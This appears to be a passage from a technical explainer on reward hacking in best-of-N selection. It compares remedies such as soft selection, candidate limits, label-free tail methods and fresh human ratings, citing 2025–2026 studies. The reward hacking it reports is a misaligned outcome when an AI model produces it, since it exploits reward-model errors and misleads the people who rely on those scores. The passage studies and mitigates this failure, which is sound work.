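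Later results are more modest. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. No single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of error. Gui and colleagues compared soft selection with a limit on the number of candidates, choosing the limit on half of the labelled data and testing it on the other half. On the six combinations with bad top scores, both methods gained about 9 points over best-of-32. Across all 65 combinations, they gained less than 1 point. Their comparison supports softer selection or a lower limit where a check has found a problem, but gives little reason to use either everywhere.

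In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) adjust selection for each prompt without labels. They use the distribution of scores near the top of the range, and select more cautiously when many responses crowd there. They report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. But the scores alone can't show whether the highest-scoring responses are good. Gui and colleagues used the spread of top scores to predict where a limit would help, and these predictions were worse than guessing, while predictions from measures based on labelled outcomes were almost always right. Their spread statistic differs from the one in *Best-of-Tails*, so this isn't a direct test of that method.

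Of these remedies, only fresh human labels add outside evidence about what people want. They are most informative on the responses that selection picks. In the bell-curve example, a random sample of responses would make the reward model look unbiased, because its average error is zero. But the winners of best-of-16 are overrated by 1.25 on average, and ratings of 100 winners would measure that gap to within about 0.1 if people rated accurately and on the same scale.

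The developer can then retrain the reward model on these labels before an error compounds over further rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies this cycle of collecting preferences, training a reward model and optimising the language model against it. It uses a much larger reward model in place of human raters, so it leaves out the disagreements and mistakes of real people. Variety also matters in the responses being rated, because 100 ratings spread over different kinds of response can uncover several errors, while 100 ratings of near-identical winners mostly measure one.
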